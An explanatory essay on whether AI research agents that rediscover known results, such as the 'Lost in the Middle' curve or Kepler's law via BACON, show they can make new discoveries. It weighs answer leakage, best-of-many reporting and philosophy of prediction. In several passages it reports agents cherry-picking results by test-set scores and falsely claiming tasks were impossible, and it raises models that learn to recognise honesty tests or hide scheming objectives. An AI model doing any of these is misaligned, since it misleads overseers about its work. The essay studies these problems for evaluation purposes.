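# Does rediscovering known results show that an automated alignment researcher can discover new ones?

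## What is an automated alignment researcher, and why test one on known results?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Here, an agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, write and run code, and train other models. A research agent does the same kind of work on any subject. People build these systems hoping to get new results, but they usually test them on questions that people have already answered and compare the answers. Reaching a known result without access to it is called rediscovery. Researchers have argued about what rediscovery proves since the 1970s and 1980s, when hand-written programs began to re-derive old scientific laws.

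### The work, from idea to conclusion

The UK AI Security Institute defines alignment as the work of building AI systems that act on the goals people have for them and do not behave in harmful or unintended ways. The failures that researchers study are often mundane. A model might agree with a user's mistaken belief, state a falsehood under pressure despite having shown that it can give the correct answer, or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Much of the research is experimental. For example, a researcher who suspects that a certain kind of training data will make a model flatter users less might train a model on that data, measure flattery before and after, and check that the model has not become worse at arithmetic.

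OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scaling it up with vast amounts of computing power. Part of the motive is a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that many safety experts fear automated research will speed up AI's other capabilities faster than it speeds up alignment.

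Agents now do more of some parts of AI research than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. By September 2026 the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and people chose the priorities and judged the results.

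For a view of the whole loop, the clearest account comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. People pick one failure, such as deception, along with three to five public tests that measure it and a small model that exhibits it. Four "librarian" agents survey the literature. Five researcher agents then work in parallel, each repeating the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

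- The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web again, and ranks a few candidate methods.
- It writes up its first choice as a short paper with a motivation, a training objective and a description of the data, but no results. The system freezes this text before any score exists, so the agent cannot adjust its reasons to fit the outcome.
- A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for instance by training on the test material. Another check compares the code with the paper.
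- The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scores it.
- The score and the code go up on a shared forum, and the agent starts afresh with a memory file of what it has tried.

In this set-up, the automated researcher does fairly little in the last step of research, drawing the conclusion, because the score mostly determines it. Chen and colleagues chose failures with good public tests for this reason, and they contrast these failures with alignment problems for which nobody has a reliable measure of success.

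### One finding, three kinds of task

A single result can show the difference between repeating, rediscovering and discovering. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models use a long context, meaning the text a model receives along with a question. It took 2,655 real search queries, each with a Wikipedia passage that held the answer, and mixed that passage with others that were on topic but did not contain the answer, for a total of 10, 20 or 30. For each total, only the position of the answer passage varied. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was at the very start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could score lower than it did with no passages.

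Suppose a tester gives an agent this paper and asks it to rebuild the experiment and obtain the same curve. The agent would be doing replication, which means repeating a published study using its method, often with its results already known. Replication is a useful skill that takes careful reading and competent programming, but it doesn't require the agent to discover anything new.

In a rediscovery test, the tester withholds the method and the conclusion. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such tests, gives the agent only the datasets, the measure of success and the question of how accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information. The agent has to think of moving one passage while holding the others fixed, choose which positions to try, run the experiment and recognise the U-shaped pattern in the results. This takes much more than replication, but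 less than Liu and colleagues did in 2023, because the agent is already told to vary position, whereas somebody then had to suspect that position mattered.

A new discovery is a correct result that nobody had found before, and research on the same subject has since produced some. Several later studies failed to find the U, including one that used inputs of around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) explained the conflict by measuring length as a share of the longest input each model can accept. The U appears in inputs up to about half that limit. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start fades while the advantage of the end persists, so accuracy improves as the information gets closer to the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) then found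 the U in models that had not yet been trained, and traced it to their architecture. People did this work, but an agent that reached either result first would have made a new discovery, and testers would have had no known answer to check it against.

The later history also shows that grading against an existing answer sheet can penalize a correct finding. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that the shape and strength of the effect vary with the model, the length of the input and the task. An agent that happened to fill its models' contexts to the limit, and honestly reported seeing no U, would probably lose marks against the 2023 conclusion even though it was right.

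### New to whom?

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it. The idea is also H-creative (H for historical) if it has never occurred to anyone else. Boden wrote that programs that re-derived centuries-old scientific laws aimed "merely for P-creativity".

That "merely" can mislead, because Boden thought P-creativity the more important of the two for anyone who wants to know how ideas arise. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves no less credit because Shakespeare had the idea first. She would deserve less if an adult had steered her towards figures of speech beforehand and let slip one or more of the key ideas.

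This is about the strongest argument for rediscovery tests. If an agent finds the U-shaped curve unaided, its result is a rediscovery only because the 2023 paper came first, and the same process might have produced a result that no paper contains. But the argument holds only if the agent was unaided. A language model may have seen the paper, or summaries of it, in its training text, in which case the idea was never new to it. The wording of a task can also hint at the answer, as the adult did in the conversation. A rediscovery that depends on this kind of help is at most partly P-creative, and it is weak evidence of anything beyond the agent's memory and its ability to take a hint.

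### Why testers use known results anyway

The main reason to test on known results is cost. A tester who knows the answer can break the agent's conclusion into separate claims and have a program match them against the published ones. Wang and colleagues note that validating a new finding may take laboratory work or a large study with human experts, and that testers who want to avoid the expense tend to rely on a language model's opinion of the agent's paper or on a single performance figure. Experiments can be expensive even in computer science, which needs no laboratory. Veseli and colleagues spent about $10,000 to run their full set of experiments on one commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo. Liu and colleagues ran only part of their experiments on GPT-4 because running all of them would have cost more than $6,000. Checking either finding from scratch would cost a similar amount, and a test of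 research agents needs dozens of findings and several attempts at each.

Known results also have some smaller advantages. Testers can give the same task to next year's model and compare the results. They can also compare the agent's steps with the human researchers' steps to see where the agent went wrong, whether in the plan, the code or the interpretation of the data.

Researchers can avoid the expense by choosing an open problem that can be scored automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) did this, but warned that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

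That warning explains why it is especially tempting to use known answers in alignment. People most want to know how an advanced AI system will act when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely put it in that position to find out. Researchers measure stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests, small models with deliberately planted flaws, or readings of a model's internal activity. If an agent reports a training method that halves the rate of lying on an honesty test, the model may have become more honest, or it may only have become better at recognising honesty tests. The figure would be the same either way. In most fields, such a mistake comes out later, when somebody builds on the result and it fails. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in alignment, the failure that exposes the mistake could itself be the catastrophe.

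Testing an agent on questions with settled answers is one of the few ways to catch it being persuasive but wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, because such work includes difficult judgements whose outcomes are now known. This seems sensible, but it mostly tests the agent on questions that people were able to settle, while the worry about automated alignment research concerns questions that people can't.

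### Able to find, or fit to be believed

Suppose an agent passes a fair test and rediscovers the U-shaped curve without help. People may take this as evidence that the agent can find new results, or that we should believe the next result it reports. These claims about ability and trust are easy to confuse.

An agent is able to make discoveries if it succeeds now and then, but whether it can be trusted depends on how often its claims are right. It might be able without being trustworthy, for example if it finds something true and important in a tenth of its attempts but writes up the rest with equal confidence. It might also be reliable because it reports only what is nearly certain, and never discover anything.

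Scores on the Lost in the Middle task show the gap. Wang and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments in August 2025, score agents from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both false claims and missed ones. The best score they observed on this task was 91.7, so at least one agent could find the curve. OpenHands, an open-source agent using OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 57.0 over three runs with a standard deviation of 40.5. Three scores between 0 and 100 can only produce those figures if at least one is above 80 and at least one is below 20, so the same agent largely found the answer in one run and largely missed it in another. Newer models may well be more consistent. Wang and colleagues could tell the two runs apart because they had the 2023 paper, but someone who asks an agent an open question has only its reports to judge by, and a bad run may not be obvious from them.

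How much an agent's reliability matters depends on the field. In mathematics, an unreliable agent can be very useful because a proof-checking program will reject its bad proofs, so no one has to trust the agent. Clinical trials provide a similar check in drug research, but they are far more expensive. Some alignment problems also have good tests, and for those the agent's ability may be enough. For the rest, people would be relying on the agent's own interpretation of its experiments, and occasional brilliant rediscoveries would not justify that. They would need to know how often the agent had been wrong, and whether it is wrong more often on questions that nobody has answered.

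## How much can a successful rediscovery prove?

A rediscovery is evidence of ability only to the extent that a system without the ability would probably have failed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4:

Odds after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | can discover) / P(pass | cannot discover)

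The fraction is the chance that a system able to make new discoveries would pass the test, divided by the chance that a system unable to make them would pass.

Suppose a tester gives an agent a 20% chance of being able to make discoveries, and 70% of capable agents would pass the test, compared with 7% of incapable ones. A capable agent is then 10 times as likely to pass as an incapable one, so a pass raises the odds that the agent is capable from 1:4 to 2.5:1, a probability of about 71%. Out of 1,000 such agents, 140 of the 200 capable ones and 56 of the 800 incapable ones would pass, so 140 of the 196 passes would come from capable agents.

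Now suppose there is answer leakage, meaning that the known answer, or a large part of it, can reach the agent. If leakage lets 60% of incapable agents pass, 480 of them do, and only 140 of the 620 passes come from capable agents. A pass then raises the tester's belief that the agent is capable from 20% to about 23%, though the agent may have handed in the same work as it would have without leakage.

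The 20% is a guess, and people will disagree about it. They can still agree on how good a test is, because the fraction doesn't depend on the starting odds.

### Passing without the ability

The simplest way for an incapable agent to pass a rediscovery test is to remember the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how often models can do this. They described the input and output variables of 118 research problems to fourteen language models and asked for the published formula before showing any data. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, reproducing 44.1% of the formulas. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 by none.

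For each problem, the team also built a simulation that followed the published law with new terms added, and let the models run experiments to work out the altered law. The models recovered at least the published part 92% of the time when every model could recall the published formula, and 61% of the time when none could. The famous formulas may also be simpler, which could explain some of the gap. But the models recovered the complete altered law only 12–13% of the time, whether or not they knew the published one. Memory seems to have helped them recover the published part but not the new terms. GPT-6 did far better than the average, recovering 42% of the complete laws overall and 39% on the problems where no model could recall the published formula.

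The tester can also give away the answer through the representation, meaning the variables, concepts and operations used to state the problem. Someone who knows which few quantities to tabulate, and that a short formula connects them, has already solved much of the problem. The dispute over BACON, a discovery program from the 1970s, is largely about this. Huang and colleagues also specify the variables in advance, and they acknowledge that their test covers only part of discovery.

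A tester who knows the answer may narrow the question without noticing. *ReplicationBench* (2025) contains 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers, one of which is to find the masses at which black hole mergers peak. The instructions mention "three distinct local maxima" and give the range to search. This is fair in a replication test, where the agent has the paper, but in a rediscovery test the same wording would reveal that there are peaks to find, and how many.

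Finally, an agent can pass by trying many times and reporting the best attempt. An agent with a 7% chance of passing by luck has a 52% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A capable agent would almost certainly pass at least once, so a success reported this way raises the tester's belief that the agent is capable from 20% to only 33%, compared with 71% for a success on a single attempt. In the *ReplicationBench* runs of 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 22% on average and 39% when only the best of several attempts counted.

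Sometimes the agent itself chooses which results to report, and the tester doesn't see the choice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, and favoured high scores even when the results on the training or validation data were weak. A language model that audited only the finished papers for this and similar faults was right 51% of the time, about chance level. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. A tester therefore needs the whole record of attempts to judge how much a successful rediscovery proves.

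Testers can estimate some of this directly. The *ReplicationBench* team stopped the agents from running code and made them guess every answer. The models got between 1.8% and 8.3% right, so the 7% in the example above is realistic for a careful test. The team warns that these rates are not a strict upper limit on leakage. They also come from tasks with precise numerical answers, which are much harder to guess than a conclusion such as "accuracy is lowest in the middle".

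### Twenty passes through one leak

Passing twenty rediscovery tasks would be far more convincing than passing one if the tasks were independent. But an agent that can't discover new results may pass all twenty for the same reason, for instance because its training text included all twenty source papers.

Suppose 57% of incapable agents have this advantage and pass every task, while the others pass each task 7% of the time. About 60% of incapable agents will pass any single task, as before, and 57% will pass all twenty. Even on the generous assumption that 70% of capable agents also pass all twenty, the tester's confidence that an agent is capable would rise only from 22.6% after one pass to 23.5% after twenty. A tester who wrongly treated the tasks as independent would multiply the odds by 7/6 twenty times and end up about 85% confident.

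Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mistake in safety assessments. They imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all fail. More papers or tasks help only when they could mislead in different ways.

### What a failure shows

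A failure should lower the tester's belief that the agent is capable, but the size of the drop depends on how often capable agents fail. If 70% of capable agents and 7% of incapable ones pass, as originally assumed, a failure lowers the belief from 20% to about 7%. If awkward software or a tight deadline meant that only 30% of capable agents passed, a failure would lower it only to about 16%.

Agents sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with insight. In *ReplicationBench* they had up to six hours for each paper, but they often stopped early and wrongly claimed that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible. OpenAI's o4-mini ran for a median of two minutes. Quitting early is a defect in a researcher, but better instructions might fix it, so it is weak evidence of what the model could find if it persisted.

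An agent may also find a good answer and discard it. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas models considered along the way, on a scale where the best published formula gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The best formula GPT-5.4-mini considered beat the one it submitted by 0.14 on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Part of GPT-5.4-mini's trouble was judging its own ideas, which a tester who saw only the final answers would have missed.

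The agent may also have solved the problem in another way. *AInstein* (2025), a test based on machine-learning papers, separately scores whether a proposed solution addresses the problem and whether it matches the published approach. A test with only the second score would count a good original method as a failure.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question. Does evidence support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theorist already had the evidence and made the theory fit? The second case is called accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

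Many philosophers who favour prediction no longer require the predicted fact to be unknown beforehand. Under that requirement, rediscovery tests would be worthless, since somebody always knows the answer. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that a known fact can still count as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. His example was the known behaviour of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained even though, in his account, Einstein had not used it to build the theory.

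The philosopher John Worrall argues that whether a known fact supports a theory depends on whether the theory needed special adjustments to fit it. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that the planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the sky. This follows naturally from Copernicus's theory, because the earth moves too and sometimes overtakes other planets. The rival earth-centred theory needed extra circles adjusted to produce the reversals, so the old observation supports Copernicus. By the same reasoning, a known result can be a fair test of an agent if nobody gave the agent the result or shaped the agent around it.

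Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a particular data set along with the real pattern. An agent's developers can also overfit if they keep rewriting its instructions until it passes twenty tasks. They may have taught it the quirks of those tasks, and they need to test it on fresh ones to find out.

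In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that evidence supports a claim only if the claim agrees with the evidence and would very probably not have passed the test so well if the claim were false. The second requirement concerns the bottom of the fraction. In the example, an incapable agent fails the test 93% of the time without leakage and 40% of the time with it, so only the test without leakage is severe. But Mayo doesn't accept the rest of the calculation, because severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and it needs no starting odds.

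Mayo also warns against testing a claim against one weak rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is a poor test of "90% of swans are white", because many other percentages would also explain it. Testers make this mistake if they compare an agent only with a random guesser. An agent is unlikely to guess a complicated formula, but the tester also has to rule out that it has read the formula.

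### From theories to agents

These arguments are mostly about theories rather than agents. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) comes closest to the case of an agent because it considers the method that produces a theory. In its example, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, reads back the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. That prediction is no better than a guess. Another person calls all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust this person's hundredth call, since he or she evidently has some reliable method.

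Maher thinks the chemist Dmitri Mendeleyev won over other scientists in this way. Looking for numerical patterns among the elements had a poor reputation. When John Newlands presented a pattern to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried listing the elements alphabetically. In 1871 Mendeleyev used such patterns to describe three undiscovered elements. After chemists found the first two, they expected to find the third.

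This argument is very similar to the one for rediscovery tests, but it works only if the person calling the tosses had no access to the results. Someone who had secretly watched a recording of the first 99 tosses would call them all correctly without knowing anything about the hundredth. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" that evidence. A model trained on the source paper is in much the same position, though it may not be deceiving anyone.

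The philosophers' concern with how a theory came about suits agents better than theories in one respect, because a test of an agent is a test of the process that produced its answer. Critics object that a theorist's knowledge and intentions have no bearing on whether a theory is true, which is reasonable when anyone can read the theory and check it. But an agent's process is harder to examine. Worrall can work through Copernicus's theory to see whether it needed the planets' reversals, but a tester usually can't tell what a language model has absorbed. Wang and colleagues point out that even a paper's publication date is an imperfect guide to whether a model saw it in training.

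### The results that people could find

The analogy is weakest as a reason to expect past success to extend to new cases. The equations that account for Mercury's orbit also determine how far the sun bends starlight, so getting the orbit right was a reason to expect them to get the bending right. No such equations connect an agent's rediscovery of one finding to its chances on an open question. The tester has to treat the known results as a sample of research problems, and the sample is skewed because it includes only problems whose answers people managed to find and check.

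Test designers then narrow the sample further. *ReplicationBench* includes only peer-reviewed papers with several numerical results, main calculations that would run in under six hours on a standard workstation, and authors who were willing to help. These rules are sensible for a test, but an open problem may have no neat answer, or may take more than six hours of computation to solve.

Undiscovered results are not necessarily harder to find than known ones, because some questions are open only because nobody has tried to answer them, while others are open because people tried and failed. Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data and had them look for formulas that fit better than the published ones. On average, the models found a better fit for 12% of the problems whose published formula they could all recall, and for 36% of those whose formula none of them could. A law may be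 famous partly because it is hard to improve on, so tests built from famous results could make an agent look less useful than it is. However, a formula that fits the data better can still be scientifically wrong. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

For alignment, the bigger problem is that testers can only use results they can mark. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Other fields have made similar mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and an examiner in 1880 would probably have marked a machine that "rediscovered"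 it as correct. An automated alignment researcher could similarly learn to reproduce its field's shared mistakes, and the people marking its work would struggle to notice.

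## Did BACON discover Kepler's law, or was the law built into its data?

BACON is a series of programs hand-coded to find scientific laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley wrote the first in the 1970s and developed later ones with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. The four described the work in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. The programs re-derived many old laws, including Kepler's third law of 1619, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit it. Critics mostly accept that BACON found the formula, but they dispute how much of the discovery people had already made when they prepared the table.

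### Three rules and four planets

BACON compares two columns of numbers at a time. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its basic rules:

- If one quantity rises as the other rises, form their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, form their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has this value.

The program treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity and applies the rules again. The table shows the steps for four planets. D is the average distance from the sun as a multiple of the earth's, and P is the period in years.

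| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/P². This product is constant to within about 0.2%, so the program proposes D³/P² = k, which is Kepler's law.

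BACON's rules don't mention cubes or squares, so the program did work out the exponents in Kepler's law. But when Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt it in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, they found that a search just long enough to reach the law can reach only ten combinations of the two quantities.

### What the later versions added

*BACON* describes Langley's 1977 program, which worked in an artificial two-dimensional universe. The programmer chose both the attributes it could observe and the laws they obeyed. The program could not handle random error in the data. BACON.3 handled several variables by changing one at a time. For a gas, it could hold the temperature and quantity fixed, vary the pressure, and find that pressure times volume was constant. It then repeated the experiment at other temperatures to see how that constant changed. *Rediscovering Physics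 with BACON.3* reports that the program found versions of the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law, among others.

BACON.4 could also invent a quantity that nobody had measured. Its best example is Black's law, which gives the final temperature T when someone mixes two liquids with masses M₁ and M₂ and starting temperatures T₁ and T₂:

(c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)T = c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂

The c's are the specific heats of the liquids, which measure how much heat each needs to warm up. BACON received only the liquids' names, which can't go into an equation, so it gave each liquid a number based on the results of mixing it with water. Langley and Zytkow point out that this first step is circular, because the program chose the numbers to fit. But when BACON replaced the water in the first container with mercury, the same numbers still worked, which was not guaranteed in advance. In effect, BACON had invented specific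 heat, with values of 1 for water, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury.

BACON.5 reduced the search by assuming that a law treats similar objects alike. Once it had found how the first liquid's temperature affected the result, it tried the same relation for the second. BACON.6 relied more on its user, who supplied possible forms for the law, such as y = ax² + bx + c, and the program looked for the best values of a and b (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984, *The Search for Regularity*). Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, could also find where a law stops holding, as Black's law does when water freezes.

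### What people did before the program started

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as a main example of what they thought was wrong with artificial intelligence research. They argued that much of intelligence consists of turning a confusing situation into a manageable description, and that researchers skipped this work by writing the description themselves. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON received two columns of relevant data from people who knew the law.

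Critics objected to the representation of the data, which BACON's developers had chosen. Even the heading "average distance from the sun" depends on a good deal of astronomy. Observers on a moving earth see planets as points of light moving across the sky, and they need a sun-centred theory and a lot of geometry to turn those sightings into distances.

The law of refraction supports the objection more strongly than Kepler's law does. When light passes from one substance into another, the sine of the angle on one side is a fixed multiple of the sine on the other. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the historian Albrecht Heeffer reprints the data that BACON.4 received, which already contain sines. The team explained that the program couldn't consider trigonometric functions itself, so they told it to examine the sines. That left it only a ratio to find. Three of the nine rows include a sine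 greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle, so these numbers must have been calculated, not measured.

Heeffer also examined the historical data on refraction, for which Ptolemy's second-century table was the main authority for many centuries. Its angles for light passing from air into water fit the formula r = (33n − n²)/4 exactly, where r is the refracted angle in degrees and n is the incoming angle in tens of degrees. Heeffer thinks Ptolemy adjusted the measurements to make the steps between them shrink evenly, as Babylonian astronomers did in their tables. A program searching this table for the best formula would have recovered Ptolemy's adjustment instead of the law of refraction.

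For Kepler's law, the seriousness of the objection depends on the version of BACON. The first demonstration used three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which the team admitted they had contrived to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that a quadratic formula fits these numbers equally well:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

A quadratic can fit almost any three points, so the example mainly shows that three planets are too few to identify the law. Data from real planets easily rule the formula out, since it gives Mercury a year of negative length. But the example also shows that BACON's rules favour laws that multiply powers of the variables together. Many laws of physics have this form, and the people who wrote the rules knew that.

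BACON.3 used realistic distances for six planets. Heeffer objects that it received angles, from which it calculated a slope for each planet, and that Kepler's book contains no table of this kind. The objection is weak because the slopes carry the same information as the periods. The earth's slope, for example, was 0.986, the number of degrees it travels round the sun in a day. Kepler's own distances would also have worked. His 1618 figure for Saturn was 9.510, against 9.539 in BACON's data, and the difference changes D³/P² by only about 0.9%.

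In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) made a general case for hand-prepared data while defending SME, their program for finding analogies between two descriptions. They agreed that building a description and using it affect each other, but argued that researchers could still learn something by studying each separately. They also noted that SME's inputs usually included irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that other programs had produced some of those inputs for other purposes.

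The first argument works for BACON if the claim is only that simple rules can get from a good table to a law. The other points don't help it much, because its table for Kepler's law had no irrelevant columns. Chalmers and colleagues had also rejected the idea that a separate module could later supply the descriptions, since they thought making descriptions and using them were inseparable even in principle. Forbus and colleagues seem right that this goes too far. A program can be good at one part of discovery even if a complete scientist would have to keep moving between that part and others.

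BACON's developers illustrated how much a discovery can depend on the representation a program is given. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, considered what would happen if they told BACON that mixing conserves heat and that temperature is heat divided by capacity for heat. The form of Black's law then follows almost immediately, and "inductive search is essentially eliminated". The derivation becomes so obvious, they write, that it is hard to see why gifted eighteenth-century scientists had such trouble with it.

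According to the same article, the team debugged early versions of BACON mainly on Kepler's law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction. Finding these three laws again was not a fair test, because the developers had shaped the program around them. Black's law is a better test, because they hadn't designed the program with it in mind. However, the first published derivation, by BACON.4, was incomplete, and the team credits BACON.5 with the correct one.

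### Kepler and the fourteen students

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) tested how hard the last step was for people. They gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers measured. Four of the students found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Records of their reasoning show that they mostly tried possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

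This was a good result for Simon, who wanted to know how people think, because it suggests that ordinary people use BACON's method. But it makes the test look weaker, because presumably few of the students could have done Kepler's work from the start. If 4 in 14 solvers without that ability can pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a solver has it by at most 3.5, which would raise a starting belief of 20% to no more than about 47%. Fourteen people are too few to fix the rate precisely, and some of them may have been very able. Most of the students also missed the law, so the table didn't make it obvious.

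Kepler took much longer. By his own account, the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but he miscalculated and rejected it. He returned to it on 15 May and found it agreed with his seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. Heeffer argues that Kepler had spent those years on a different kind of problem. Kepler believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry and musical harmony, so he took proportions from mathematics and checked them against the planets. In 1599 he had calculated the sizes of the orbits from musical ratios.

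Heeffer concludes that Kepler did not find the law by looking for patterns in data, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues had called it "a product of pure Baconian induction". Heeffer acknowledges that Kepler never explained how he got the idea, so both claims go beyond the evidence. BACON's developers didn't need their claim, because Langley and colleagues say they wanted methods sufficient to make such discoveries, whether or not the historical scientists used them. Langley and Zytkow also concede that the programs' detailed steps differ from those of scientists such as Ohm and Black. So the history counts against BACON as an account of how Kepler thought, but has less bearing on what the program could do.

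Another objection is that BACON didn't have to find its problem. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi raised this objection against Simon in 1988. Much of a scientist's achievement may lie in seeing that there is a question to ask, and somebody had to suspect that a single formula connected distance and period before anyone could make the table. Simon's general view, which he argues for in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, was that the processes of discovery are just applications of those of problem solving. On that view, finding a good question could be one more problem to solve.

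Bradshaw and colleagues describe a hypothesis from 1958 that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving, and is distinguished by the vagueness of its problems and the persistence of the people who work on them. That may be true, but BACON is poor evidence for it because its problem wasn't vague. The program had two columns of data and instructions to look for a constant. Its developers acknowledge this limit, saying that they studied only the step from data to laws, and not the gathering of data or the invention of instruments.

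In 1989, the philosopher Peter Slezak cited BACON against sociologists who held that social causes determine what scientists believe. He argued that a computer had reached the same laws as scientists without belonging to a society. But this argument holds only if the program did the work alone, and people who belonged to a society chose its columns of data.

### Changing the units, the columns and the noise

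Some of these objections can be tested, because they predict that BACON would fail on less convenient data. The easiest change is to the units. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, worked through Kepler's law with distances in millions of miles and periods in days. The constant came out near 6.03 instead of 1, and all five planets were within 0.1% of the average. The law survives such a change because multiplying a column by a fixed number doesn't affect whether its values rise or fall, or how much they vary in percentage terms. BACON could even find a form of the gas law with temperatures on a scale that didn't start at absolute zero. A harder change would be to replace distance from the sun with distance from the earth, which varies from month to month. BACON's three rules would then have no simple law to find.

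Irrelevant variables are more of a problem. If changing a variable in an experiment made no difference to the result, BACON.3 recorded that it was irrelevant and carried on. But nobody can change a planet's size while holding its distance fixed. In a table of observations, an irrelevant column varies along with the others, and the program would have to reject accidental patterns in five or six rows. Ten columns would make 45 pairs, only one of which is distance and period. None of the runs on Kepler's law described above included an irrelevant column, so they don't show whether BACON could have picked out the right pair.

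The order of the variables can also give away part of the answer. In the published runs on Black's law, BACON always varied the temperatures first. Langley and Zytkow show that it fails if it starts with a mass instead. With 1 unit of water at 20 degrees and a mass M₂ at 40 degrees in a second container, the final temperature is 20(1 + 2M₂)/(1 + M₂), a relation BACON's rules can't find. FAHRENHEIT partly solved this problem by setting a difficult variable aside and returning to it later.

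To test the effect of noise, Miller and Banerjee added 3% random error to data that obeyed the ideal gas law and divided the measurements into nine groups. Seven groups led to the correct first step, that pressure times volume is constant, and two led to something else. The original BACON.3 required every group to agree, so it would have stopped there. A new version, which chose the most common answer and averaged the results, recovered the right form of the law with slightly wrong numbers. But Miller and Banerjee followed Langley in counting a law as found if any combination of the program's settings found it. This is like reporting the best of several attempts, and someone with an unsolved problem wouldn't know which combination's result to trust.

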